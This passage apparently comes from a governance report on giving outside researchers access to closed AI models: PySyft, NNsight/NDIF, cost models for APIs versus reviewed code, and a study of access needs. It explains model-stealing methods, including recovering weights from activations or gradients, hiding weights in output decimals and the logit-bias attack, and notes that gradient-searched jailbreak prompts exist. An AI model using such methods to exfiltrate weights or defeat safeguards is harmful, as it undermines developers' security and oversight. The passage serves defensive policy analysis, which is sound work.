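Researchers may also wait a long time before they can submit any code. KInIT first applied to TikTok in December 2023 and did not get working access until September 2025, after two rejections and contradictory messages about which tool it could use, as it recounts in *When Research APIs Close the Door*. American statistical agencies are much faster. They received 317 applications for confidential data through their shared portal in 2025, and took an average of 53 days to review those that needed only one agency's approval, according to NCSES's *Standard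 Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

### Questions the owner would rather not answer

More staff can fix slow review but won't help if the owner doesn't want the answer published. Beers and Toner note that in every PySyft deployment up to the time they wrote, owners could refuse any research question.

In the tutorial, the owner has even more power than that, because the owner sees the result before deciding whether to release it. A company could approve a reasonable question, find the answer embarrassing, and refuse to release it. If ten researchers asked about toxicity and the company released only the seven most flattering answers, the public would get a misleading picture even though every published number was correct. With a fixed API, the researcher usually gets the reply before anyone at the company has read it.

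It is hard to tell how often owners refuse. The Bennett Institute's figures for OpenSAFELY cover the number and speed of reviews but not their outcomes. The other precedents show how much discretion an owner can keep. At the American centers, staff release only results within the approved project, so a researcher who finds something unexpected may need new permission to report it. Projects that use the Census Bureau's data must also benefit the bureau's own data programs. An AI company with a similar rule could reject most adversarial audits.

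Owners can also close the system after approving a project. In 2025 four American agencies paused their reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets. One of them, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, suspended all but six of its datasets and cancelled most of the projects using the suspended ones, citing a lack of resources. Democracy Reporting International's login for TikTok stopped working before the agreed period was over, and TikTok didn't explain why. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

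OpenSAFELY limits this discretion in two ways that an AI company could copy. Its checkers, who have included university staff, judge whether an output is safe to release and fits the approved project, not whether the result is welcome. According to its documentation, the service also keeps a public record of who ran code on the patient data and when, and of what it released. If an AI company kept a similar record and withheld an embarrassing result, the record would at least show that someone had run the code. Researchers write their code using only dummy data, so OpenSAFELY can be confident that the code contains nothing private and can publish all of it.

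Even with this arrangement, researchers can still face delays in publishing. OpenSAFELY users need approval to publish their papers, and in December 2024 the service told them that responses were late because it was revising the process.

OpenMined has no technical way to overcome an owner's refusal to give access. It assumes that owners want to help auditors but are held back by worries about privacy, security and intellectual property. Beers and Toner propose legislation that would make unwilling owners comply with important research. They argue that the technology has made such laws more reasonable, since owners can no longer treat those worries as conclusive reasons to refuse.

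### Data that other organisations hold

Some audits need data that the model's owner has never had. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refused older users more often than younger ones last year. The usage log records refusals but may not include users' ages, which a bank or health insurer would know. The auditor has to match each refusal to the user's age, so averages from each organisation would not be enough. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns more generally that anonymised or pared-down data can hide disparities.

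The traditional solution is an intermediary that every party trusts to hold its data. OpenMined considers this nearly impractical. An organisation that understands both banking and health care well enough to protect both kinds of data probably works in one of those industries, and so has a conflict of interest. Each additional party makes a suitable intermediary harder to find.

OpenMined proposes replacing the intermediary with a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that can prove which software it is running. In the example, the chatbot's owner and the insurer would each load their data into the enclave and give the auditor mock versions. The auditor would write code that matches records across the two datasets, perhaps by email address, and returns the refusal rate for each age group. The enclave would run the code only if both organisations approved it. Neither would see the other's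 data, and the auditor would see only the rates.

OpenMined admits it has not worked out how the organisations would find one another, or how each could judge a request without seeing what the others had contributed. The method also covers only people who appear in both datasets, and an insurer's customers may not be typical of the chatbot's users. Mock data would not show how many people match, so the auditor might learn only at the end that there were too few to compare.

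Every added organisation can also delay a request or refuse it. In 2025, applications for American statistical data that needed approval from more than one agency took an average of 129 days to review, more than twice as long as those that needed approval from only one. Those agencies belong to the same government and share an application form, whereas an AI company, a hospital and a bank would have much less in common.

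The Christchurch Call researchers suggested adding more data sources in later work. The nearest example may be a project Beers and Toner mention, in which OpenMined is helping the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly. The project could show whether the method works between organisations, but those agencies are not auditing an AI product.

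### PySyft at AI companies

When OpenMined wrote its case study on the Christchurch Call, PySyft was not ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help. The next step was a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute tested a model on a set of biology questions, and each side could approve or reject every computation. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but no secrets were at risk because the model (GPT-2) and the questions were already public.

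OpenMined has also shown how an outsider could search a model's training data. In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the evaluator studies mock data and then writes queries for the private data, much as in the toxicity audit. The AI laboratory in the demonstration is fictional, according to the notes to the accompanying code, *llm-training-data-eval*.

In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through PySyft, in a test with real secrets on both sides (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes third-party auditing of frontier AI, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights,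 and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the aim was to keep the test questions from the developer, since a model that has already seen them can get a misleadingly high score.

This was an advance for PySyft, but the evaluators were still sending prompts to a model and scoring its replies, which they could also have done through an ordinary text endpoint. PySyft added secrecy but did not let them ask a new type of question. OpenMined also mentions pilots and partnerships with Microsoft, Meta and Reddit, but it has not described any AI company letting outsiders run code on a chatbot's real usage log. OpenMined chose that use for its first tutorial and called it the most important.

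The work at Dailymotion and LinkedIn suggests that the software could handle chatbot logs. These logs are more sensitive than lists of recommended posts, though, because people type their medical worries and their employers' secrets into chatbots. The reviewer would have to make sure that none of this appeared in the results.

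## Running experiments on a model's internals from outside

The third example question is whether a model represents a statement as false while asserting it, and the evidence for that is in the model's activations.

Researchers can look for that evidence by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher collects perhaps 1,000 statements she knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". She runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer after the last word, as a list of numbers h. The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, she can apply it to a false claim the model has made to a user. A low p would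 suggest that the network represents the claim as it does other falsehoods.

Casper and colleagues cite work that found truth-like features in some networks, but they call the methods imperfect. A probe may have learned something that only correlates with falsehood, such as how odd a sentence sounds.

They also suggest using probes to show that something is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently. It is hard to show that no classifier can do this, because one the auditor didn't try might have succeeded.

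### Reading, changing, gradients and fine-tuning

A probe only reads activations. To find out whether those activations affect the answer, researchers change them during a run. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give an example in *NNsight and NDIF* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model normally completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". At one early layer, they replaced its activations for the end of the word "Louvre" with those from a matching sentence about the Colosseum, and the model answered "Rome". Researchers call this activation patching. A similar test would help with the question about false statements. If shifting the activations in the direction w changes what the model asserts, the probe has probably found something the model uses.

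Gradients measure how much a number L computed from the output, such as the probability of "Paris", would change if each activation changed slightly. Patching every layer of an 80-layer model at every token of a 100-token prompt would take 8,000 runs, but a researcher can use gradients to estimate the effect of each patch as (h′ − h)·∂L/∂h, where h is the original activation and h′ its replacement. Estimating all 8,000 effects takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. The estimate is less reliable when h and h′ are far apart. Gradients also speed up the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that the prompts found this way often look like gibberish to people.

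Fine-tuning changes a model's weights or adds to them. In LoRA, a method that takes less computing power than training all the weights, the researcher keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Because W doesn't change, one person can train A and B while others use the same copy of the model.

### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

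Researchers usually run these experiments on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, which takes a lot of hardware. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics chips (GPUs). Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. They found that in 2024 the median released model was about ten times as large as the median model studied in these papers, up from 2.7 times in 2019–2020.

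Researchers built two tools to narrow the gap. NNsight is a free Python library for writing experiments on a network's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs those experiments on its own copies of large models.

In one example, a researcher wants to set three neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10 and see how the model completes "The truth is the". Her three lines of code name the prompt, set the neurons and mark the output for saving. NNsight turns these lines into a graph instead of running them on her computer. Each node in the graph is one operation, and links show where the experiment takes a value from the model and where it puts one back. The graph can't contain a loop. For instance, an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because the value at layer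 20 depends on layer 10.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and NDIF puts it in the queue for that model. When the model's run reaches the chosen layer, the server carries out the researcher's operations and then lets the run continue. The server sends back the values she marked for saving. In this case the three neurons reverse the meaning of the answer, so the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

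Researchers don't need the model's weights on their own machines. NNsight downloads only a skeleton of the model, which gives the name and dimensions of each part. Before sending an experiment, NNsight can use placeholder numbers to check that it fits the skeleton. The skeleton serves the same purpose as mock data in PySyft.

NNsight has moved away from the graph since the 2024 paper. According to its current guide, the library now compiles the researcher's code and runs it directly beside the model, pausing the code until each value is ready. This lets researchers use ordinary Python, such as an "if" statement that depends on an activation, but it also gives the server less predictable code to check. The contents list of the technical documentation includes a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote runs on NDIF, so the server presumably restricts which libraries the code can use. NDIF returns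 any text the code prints along with the saved values, so the owner of a closed model would have to check that text too.

The guide's stages for a remote request include a check of the user's key and a wait in the queue, but no human review. NDIF can skip the review that takes days at OpenSAFELY because it serves models whose weights are already public.

### Speed, hardware and models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a patching experiment on 32 example sentences. On a dedicated computing node, Llama 3.1 70B took 44 seconds to load and 2.0 seconds to run the experiment. On NDIF, which keeps models loaded, setup took 0.7 seconds and the experiment took 2.4. With the 8B model, the experiment took about three times as long on NDIF as on the node (1.0 seconds against 0.3), because the delay from communicating with the server is roughly the same for small and large models. NDIF is therefore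 faster for running one experiment on a large model. Someone who owns enough GPUs to load the model once and run thousands of experiments would finish sooner on their own hardware.

In tests, NDIF was much faster at patching than Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. Petals users change activations on their own machines, so the activations have to travel to the user and back in the middle of a run. NDIF avoided this delay by making the changes on the server and returning only the final measurements.

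In a test with up to 100 simulated users sharing a model on one GPU, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users because the server ran their requests one after another. A researcher can reduce the wait by bundling several runs into one request, including runs that use values from earlier ones.

By mid-2026 the service had 32 GPUs at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. The page lists the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm". It also reports that more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and offers to load other models on request. Access is free, but only researchers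 and students with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly funded hardware, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

These are large models by academic standards, but they are well behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024.

### Three degrees of flexibility

A company that wanted to allow such experiments on a closed model would have to decide how much researchers could program.

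A company could build one endpoint for each operation, as OpenAI did for fine-tuning. The researcher uploads training examples and gets a modified model to query, and the company writes all the code that accesses the weights. The company still has to check the examples and monitor how people use the modified model, since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A similar endpoint for studying how a model represents false statements could take labelled statements, train a probe at a chosen layer and return the scores. Researchers couldn't use that endpoint for patching. One endpoint is unlikely to cover even every kind of fine-tuning. For example, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to choose the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

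A restricted language lets researchers combine permitted operations in ways the company didn't plan for. The graphs in the 2024 paper are written in such a language, built from the 217 basic operations of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The language supports reading, patching, gradients and LoRA training. A server can automatically inspect a graph and reject one that would save a weight matrix. It is harder to work out what a series of individually harmless operations does in combination.

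Researchers who can run arbitrary code on a model can do anything that the company's staff can do. Anthropic has an internal tool called Garçon that lets its researchers attach any code to a running model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that users can't safely share a model when each can run any code, so each needs a separate copy, which is expensive. Outsiders' code would also have to run in a closed environment, which Brundage and colleagues call a clean room. The company can't list in advance everything the code might do, so it has to isolate the machine and check whatever leaves it. This is difficult because a program could hide pieces of the weights in the last decimal places of harmless-looking averages.

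Casper and colleagues suggest either using OpenMined's approach, with a mock model as well as mock data, or working in a secure room at the company. They compare the second option to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit sites in person.

The current version of NNsight is somewhere between a restricted language and arbitrary code. That is reasonable for public models, but a company with secret weights would probably want something closer to the original graphs.

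### What activations and gradients reveal about the weights

Researchers can work out weights that never leave the server if they can see enough of what those weights do. Much of a neural network consists of steps of the form y = Wx, where x is a list of n activations, W is a matrix of weights and y is the result. Suppose a researcher records y for n values of x, none of which is a linear combination of the others. If she puts the values of x side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding results as the columns of Y, then Y = WX, and she can calculate the weights exactly as W = YX⁻¹.

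If a researcher can also set the activations, she can find W without the algebra. Setting one entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0 makes y equal to a column of W. Gradients also work, because the gradient of one entry of y with respect to x is a row of W.

Real systems round their numbers, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) notes that an attacker can't restore the detail this removes from the returned values, however precise the later calculations are. But the paper also describes how to use chosen inputs and their outputs to recover the weights of a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. An ordinary text endpoint doesn't expose a single block's inputs and outputs, but a service for experiments on internals would. Several stages of the attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) also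 depend on gradients and hidden activations that a normal interface doesn't provide.

Casper and colleagues argue that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop an outsider from copying a model. A small subset of the weights would probably be of little use to her, but the products of weights and activations might let her rebuild the model. They want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else settles the dispute.

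David Bau, who leads the NDIF project, would limit how much data researchers can download. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), he argues that they can do nearly all their analysis on the server and take away very little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If 200 researchers conspired to extract the weights, each using a full daily allowance of 50 megabytes, they would need 200 days, and a vigilant company would notice.

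The data needed to answer the question about false statements fits well within such a limit. For a layer with 8,192 activations, the raw values for 1,000 statements take up about 16 megabytes. If the server trains the probe and returns only one score per statement, the researcher downloads a few kilobytes.

A download limit gives less protection to small secrets, such as a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, which may be only a few dozen tokens long. NNsight's skeleton also reveals how many layers a model has and how wide they are, which many companies don't publish. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that owners could also alter outputs to prevent reverse engineering. However, noise that hides the weights may also hide a weak signal in the activations. Reuel and colleagues list how different forms of access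 affect the risk of model theft as an open research question.

### Who offers it

No developer of a leading closed model appears to have offered outsiders a general service for running experiments on the model's internals in 2025 or 2026. NDIF describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes. The interpretability company Goodfire has worked inside OpenAI, but under a private arrangement. Outsiders can study the internals of gpt-oss-20B on NDIF, but that is a small model that OpenAI released openly, not one of the models behind ChatGPT.

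Software isn't the main obstacle, because NDIF's code is public. A company could run the service on its own machines without giving anyone the weights, but the company would then see every experiment. Bau would prefer to have some models run by neutral hosts that don't compete with developers or their customers. A closed developer would have to trust such a host with its weights, which would be a big step for a company that doesn't let outsiders see even its model's activations.

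AI companies may have their own reasons to build much of what outside researchers need. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, predicts that these companies will want to rely less on trusting their employees. They would then need interfaces, including ones for fine-tuning, that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. Extending these to outside researchers would be relatively easy, though the commenter doesn't predict that companies will do it and warns that fine-tuning interfaces might still leak sensitive intellectual property.

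## How costs grow as questions multiply and diverge

A simple model helps test OpenMined's claim that fixed APIs scale badly when researchers ask different kinds of questions. The staff hours in it are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose researchers bring an owner n questions that fall into m types. With a fixed API, the owner spends b hours building an endpoint for each type, and every further question of that type is free. With flexible query access, the owner builds no endpoints but spends r hours reviewing each question. If the two designs cost the same to set up and run, the fixed API takes b × m hours and flexible access takes r × n. The totals are equal when

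n/m = b/r

so the result depends on the average number of questions per type. If an endpoint takes 200 hours to build (five weeks of one engineer's time) and a review takes 8 (one working day), the designs break even at 25 questions per type.

| Types among 1,000 questions | Questions per type | Fixed API, hours | Flexible access, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 25 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
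| 500 | 2 | 100,000 | 8,000 |

Flexible access takes the same number of hours in every row because the owner reviews all 1,000 questions, whatever they are about. If researchers bring 2,000 questions of the same ten types, the hours for flexible access double to 16,000, while the fixed API still takes 2,000. OpenSAFELY's reviewers have seen their workload grow in this way. The Bennett Institute reports that review requests rose from fewer than 10 a month in 2021 to more than 40 a month by late 2022, largely because more projects were using the service.

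### Endpoints that nobody builds

An owner would build a few of the 500 endpoints rather than spend 100,000 hours on all of them. It would leave the other questions unanswered, which takes no work. Burnat and Davidson give an example from social media, where TikTok's selective research API keeps outsiders from evaluating its recommendation system independently.

A fairer comparison is how many questions each design can handle on the same budget. With 2,000 hours, an owner can build ten endpoints or review 250 questions. If the 1,000 questions fall evenly into 10 types, the endpoints cover all of them, but if they fall evenly into 500 types, the endpoints cover only 20. Reviewers get through 250 in either case.

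The owner also chooses which ten endpoints to build, and may avoid those likely to embarrass it. It can refuse awkward questions under flexible access too, but the researcher can then tell people which question it refused.

### Why variety is cheap for behaviour and expensive for logs

Researchers can study almost every question about a model's behaviour through a single text endpoint. The owner has already built it for paying customers, so letting researchers use it costs almost nothing extra.

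The number of questions is also large. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. At eight hours each, reviewing one question per paper would have taken about 165,000 hours, or roughly 90 years of one person's work. Some of these papers presumably used the model as a tool rather than studying it, but a reviewer would have had to read those requests too.

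Owners can't let an endpoint return raw usage logs, training data or activations, because that would expose users' conversations, or values from which an outsider might reconstruct the weights. The analysis therefore has to run on the owner's side, and a new kind of analysis usually needs new code there. OpenMined's claim is mainly about these kinds of data.

Researchers have many reasons to want more than the ability to prompt a model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists safety incident reports, fine-tuning data, usage logs and internal test results as information that only the companies hold. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that someone testing a chatbot's safeguards may only need to prompt it, while research on child safety may require the training data. Audits of LAION-5B, an openly published dataset used to train image generators, found child sexual abuse material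 that nobody could have discovered by prompting a finished model.

Even for logs, the number of types depends on how the owner designs the endpoints. An endpoint that returns the monthly rate of toxic replies answers a narrow set of questions. An owner could build one that accepts any yes-or-no question in plain English, has a language model apply it to a sample of conversations, and returns the percentage of yes answers. One such endpoint might replace dozens of narrow ones. Researchers could use it to find out how often people sought medical advice in June, or how often the chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medication. They couldn't use it to find out whether the same people came back the next week, or to match conversations with hospital records. The language model would also make mistakes, and researchers would need a way to measure them.

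### How stable the two costs are

AI coding tools reduce the time needed to build an endpoint, but they mostly speed up the coding. Suppose coding takes 150 of the 200 hours, and privacy checks, security tests and documentation take the other 50. If AI cuts the coding to 15 hours, the endpoint takes 65 hours and the break-even point falls from 25 questions per type to about eight. The remaining work may also be harder to staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few people experienced in setting up safeguards for outside access, and that those people may not have time to do it.

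Automatic review, which OpenMined suggests doing with privacy software, raises the number of questions needed before a fixed endpoint saves time. If it cut the average review to one hour, an endpoint that took 200 hours to build would save time only after 200 questions of its type.

Software can already do some of this checking. The Bennett Institute's *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021) describes a proof of concept that used a product called Cantabular to check tables of results against written rules, such as a minimum number of people per cell. Such rules work because the tables have a predictable form. An owner can therefore automate review most easily for routine questions, which an endpoint could also answer. Unusual questions, the main reason to offer flexible access, would still need human review.

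Eight hours may be too high an estimate even for human review, since OpenSAFELY's checkers usually take less than half an hour, though they review only the results. But a project rarely needs just one review. If a typical question takes three rounds at eight hours each, the break-even point drops to about eight questions per type. AI auditors that write their own analysis code could submit many more rounds than people do.

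Assuming that both approaches take equally long to set up probably favours flexible access. OpenMined lists practical problems that organisations face when installing its software, such as avoiding new holes in a firewall and working with partners who update their software at different times. A company that already sells access through an API has solved many such problems for its customers. If flexible access took an extra 2,000 hours to set up, 1,000 questions would have to fall into 50 types, rather than 40, before it took as little work as the fixed API. With 500 types, it would still take far less work.

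The model also leaves out researchers' own time. If submitting code takes them 12 hours more per question than using an endpoint, flexible access takes the owner and researchers a combined 20 hours per question, and building an endpoint saves time overall once there are more than ten questions of the same type. An owner that considers only its own budget will therefore build too few endpoints.

### What researchers need: Bucknall and Trager's study

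*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how much researchers' needs differ. It divides access to a model into 19 forms, including sampling its replies, seeing word probabilities, fine-tuning it, reading or changing its internals, and learning about its training data. Bucknall and Trager checked which forms researchers had used in 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers.

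To find the papers, they started with safety research published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and added papers that cited it. They sorted the results into evaluation, alignment, interpretability and robustness. Alignment research tries to make models do what their users want, interpretability research explains how models work inside, and robustness research tries to keep models reliable under attack or in unfamiliar situations.

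| Research area | Papers | Papers that used only an API | Access the research relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning; sets of related models |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | Repeated sampling; sets of related models |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | Word probabilities; fine-tuning; gradients |

Almost every paper sampled from a model, but most also needed other forms of access. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers also fine-tuned a model. In August 2023, OpenAI's API offered 5 of the 19 forms of access, Anthropic's offered 3 and Google's offered 2. None of the three APIs let researchers read or change a model's internals. OpenAI has since begun phasing out fine-tuning, one of the five forms it offered.

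AI companies produced 37 of the 66 papers. Of those 37, 26 studied only models the researchers had internal access to, and only one relied solely on an API. The sample therefore doesn't represent outside research, but it shows what people study when they can access almost everything.

The interviews suggest that published papers understate the demand for deeper access. Seven of the twelve researchers, all based mainly at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. One had dropped entire projects for lack of access. Seven mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which made smaller open models a poor substitute. One said that when told to let X stand for sunflowers, GPT-4 easily continued to talk about X, but the large open models of the time did not.

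Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. Bucknall and Trager cite an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way. An endpoint that returned a few facts about each model's training would have prevented the mistake at almost no cost per question.

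People who evaluate models were more content. One said there was still "lots of low-hanging fruit" in studying inputs and outputs alone, though another found it expensive to run enough samples for statistically significant results. Interpretability researchers were the least content, and one said that at the current level of understanding "you'd need everything".

These findings support part of OpenMined's claim. Researchers clearly need many forms of access, but 19 forms is far fewer than 500 types of question. At 200 hours each, 19 endpoints would take 3,800 hours, the same as reviewing 475 questions. If one endpoint per form were enough, a research community with more than 475 questions would be better off with a fixed API.

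It wouldn't be enough, though. Three of the forms require the researcher's own code by definition: fine-tuning with a custom measure of error, running custom calculations on a model's internals, and using such calculations to change those internals. Access to training data is also broad, ranging from checking whether one sentence is in the data to downloading all of it, with very different analyses in between.

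Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would offer more information about each model, word probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, stable model versions, fine-tuning and sets of related models. They left out access to model internals because it was sensitive and the methods for studying internals were immature. The second reason has weakened since 2023, because researchers now routinely run experiments on the internals of large open models through NDIF.

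Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address similar questions in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded study that drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They distinguish seven kinds of access, including two missing from Bucknall and Trager's list: the tools and network connections around a model, and the hardware it runs on. They agree that needs vary by research area, but they base this on earlier research, including Bucknall and Trager's, so it isn't independent confirmation.

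Neither list includes usage logs, so both probably understate how varied outsiders' questions are. Nobody appears to have counted researchers' questions by type, and an owner would need those counts to choose between the designs.

### Mixed designs

An owner doesn't have to choose one design for everything. It can build endpoints for common questions and review the rare ones.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions fall evenly into 10 types, and the other 200 are all different. A purely fixed API would need 210 endpoints and take 42,000 hours, while purely flexible access would take 8,000 hours. The owner could answer all the questions in 3,600 hours by building endpoints for the 10 common types (2,000 hours) and reviewing the 200 unusual questions (1,600 hours).

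This assumes that the owner knows in advance which questions will be common. If it doesn't, it can review every question at first and build an endpoint for each type of question after reviewing 25 of them. By then it has spent 200 hours on reviews, as long as the endpoint will take to build. In the worst case, no more questions of that type arrive and the owner has spent 400 hours instead of 200, so it never spends more than twice what it would have with perfect foresight. In the example, this rule takes 5,600 hours, which is still less than reviewing everything.

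The owner can save more time by turning approved code into an endpoint, because a researcher has already written and tested the main calculation. If the conversion takes 80 hours instead of 200, it is worth doing after ten questions, and the total falls to 3,200 hours.

The toxicity audit from OpenMined's tutorial would be a good candidate for an endpoint. An engineer could let researchers choose the month, language and classifier, and have the endpoint return no results for groups of fewer than, say, 1,000 replies. This minimum is necessary because an endpoint has to be safe for every input it accepts, and the reviewer approved only one calculation on one dataset.

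PySyft provides most of the components this requires. In an example from OpenMined's *Code API*, a rule ties the researcher's function to one dataset, so approving the function doesn't give access to the rest of the server. OpenMined's *Custom API Endpoints* explains how an owner can register a function under a permanent name, with one version that returns mock data and another that uses the private data.

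OpenSAFELY already reuses code in a similar way. Its *Reusable actions* distinguishes scripts written for a single study from "reusable actions", which any study can run with its own settings. The reusable ones do common jobs such as cross-tabulations and summary statistics, and are kept in a public collection of 11 code repositories, a small number for a service of this size. They mainly save researchers from rewriting the same code, because people still check results before release.

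The model gives every question equal weight, though some matter more than others. An owner may have good reason to build an endpoint for a single evaluator who is testing for a catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues include such "bespoke testing endpoints" among the richer forms of access that thorough assessments require. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to how much a model has changed, with black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change. An owner could use a similar rule to decide when to spend scarce review hours.

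### Standard questions and varied ones

Building endpoints only for common questions also encourages researchers to ask the same ones, which makes their results easier to compare. If five companies each report the rate of toxic replies using the same classifier, sampling method and definition of a reply, readers can see how the companies differ and how each one changes over time. If five auditors each write their own code, a difference between two companies may only reflect a difference in the code. Charnock and colleagues also expect standard procedures to reduce the time that evaluators and companies spend negotiating terms before a test begins.

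Results can be compared over time only if researchers know which model they tested. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. About a third of the papers that used closed models had used at least one that its owner had shut down by June 2026. An endpoint could help by attaching the exact version to every result.

The drawback of standard questions is that model owners can prepare for them. If every auditor uses the same 200 prompts to test whether a model treats old and young users differently, a company can correct the model's answers to those prompts and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A company could likewise train its model to avoid the words that a published toxicity classifier penalises, and the model might still insult people in more polite language.

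Auditors can vary their questions while keeping the endpoint standard, because a text endpoint accepts any prompt. An auditor could write 1,000 prompts, publish a random half and keep the rest for the next round. Suppose a new model passes 95% of the published prompts and 88% of the unpublished ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so a seven-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The auditor split the prompts at random, so the published ones should be no easier, and the most likely explanation is that the model's training included them. This works only once unless the auditor can hide the unpublished prompts from the model's owner, as PySyft did in Google DeepMind's test, or writes new ones each time.

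Many questions asked under flexible access are about the past, which limits how the owner can prepare for them, even though it normally reads each question before running it. If an auditor submits code in July to measure how often the chatbot insulted people in June, the company can no longer change what the chatbot said. It could only refuse to run the code or tamper with the log.

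## What repeated and open-ended queries can leak

An owner that answers outsiders' queries could expose its model, its users' private data or its trade secrets. Outsiders can copy a model by stealing its weights or by training another model on its answers. An answer can also reveal what a particular user typed. Trade secrets include how the owner built the model, where the training data came from and what customers use the product for.

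A text endpoint mainly puts the model itself at risk, because each reply could help someone train a copy. It doesn't expose other users' conversations, but the model may repeat personal details from its training data. Hurel and colleagues cite work that recovered part of GPT-2's training data.

Flexible access to usage logs has nearly the opposite risks. If the owner releases only counts and averages, someone trying to copy the model gets almost nothing to train on, but the figures come from real people's conversations. The figures may also be useful to competitors, who would like to know, for example, what share of a chatbot's customers use it to write code. Flexible access to activations or training data can put the model, personal privacy and commercial secrets all at risk, because outsiders' code runs on the weights, or on text that may contain personal details and shows how the owner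 made the model.

### What a 2024 attack revealed

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that ordinary API access could reveal exact facts about a closed model's weights. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in fees. This layer turns the network's last activations into a score for each possible next token. The recovered weights matched the real ones except for a mathematical transformation that the team could not determine. They also learned each model's width, the number of activations that feed into the final layer, which OpenAI had never confirmed. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

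For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found only the width, which cost about $200 for one and $800 for the other. They estimated that extracting the final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, respectively. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the ones beneath it. Two years later, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reported that the attack still had not been extended past one layer, and attributed this to limits on what a model's outputs can reveal rather than to researchers overlooking a method.

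The attack used word probabilities together with "logit bias", a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Every such defence has a drawback for honest customers. Without logit bias, for instance, they lose a way to restrict the model's output to certain words. Adding noise to the probabilities makes them less useful to everyone. A provider could limit how often people use logit bias on the same prompt, but it would have to track queries across all its customers, which creates a privacy risk.

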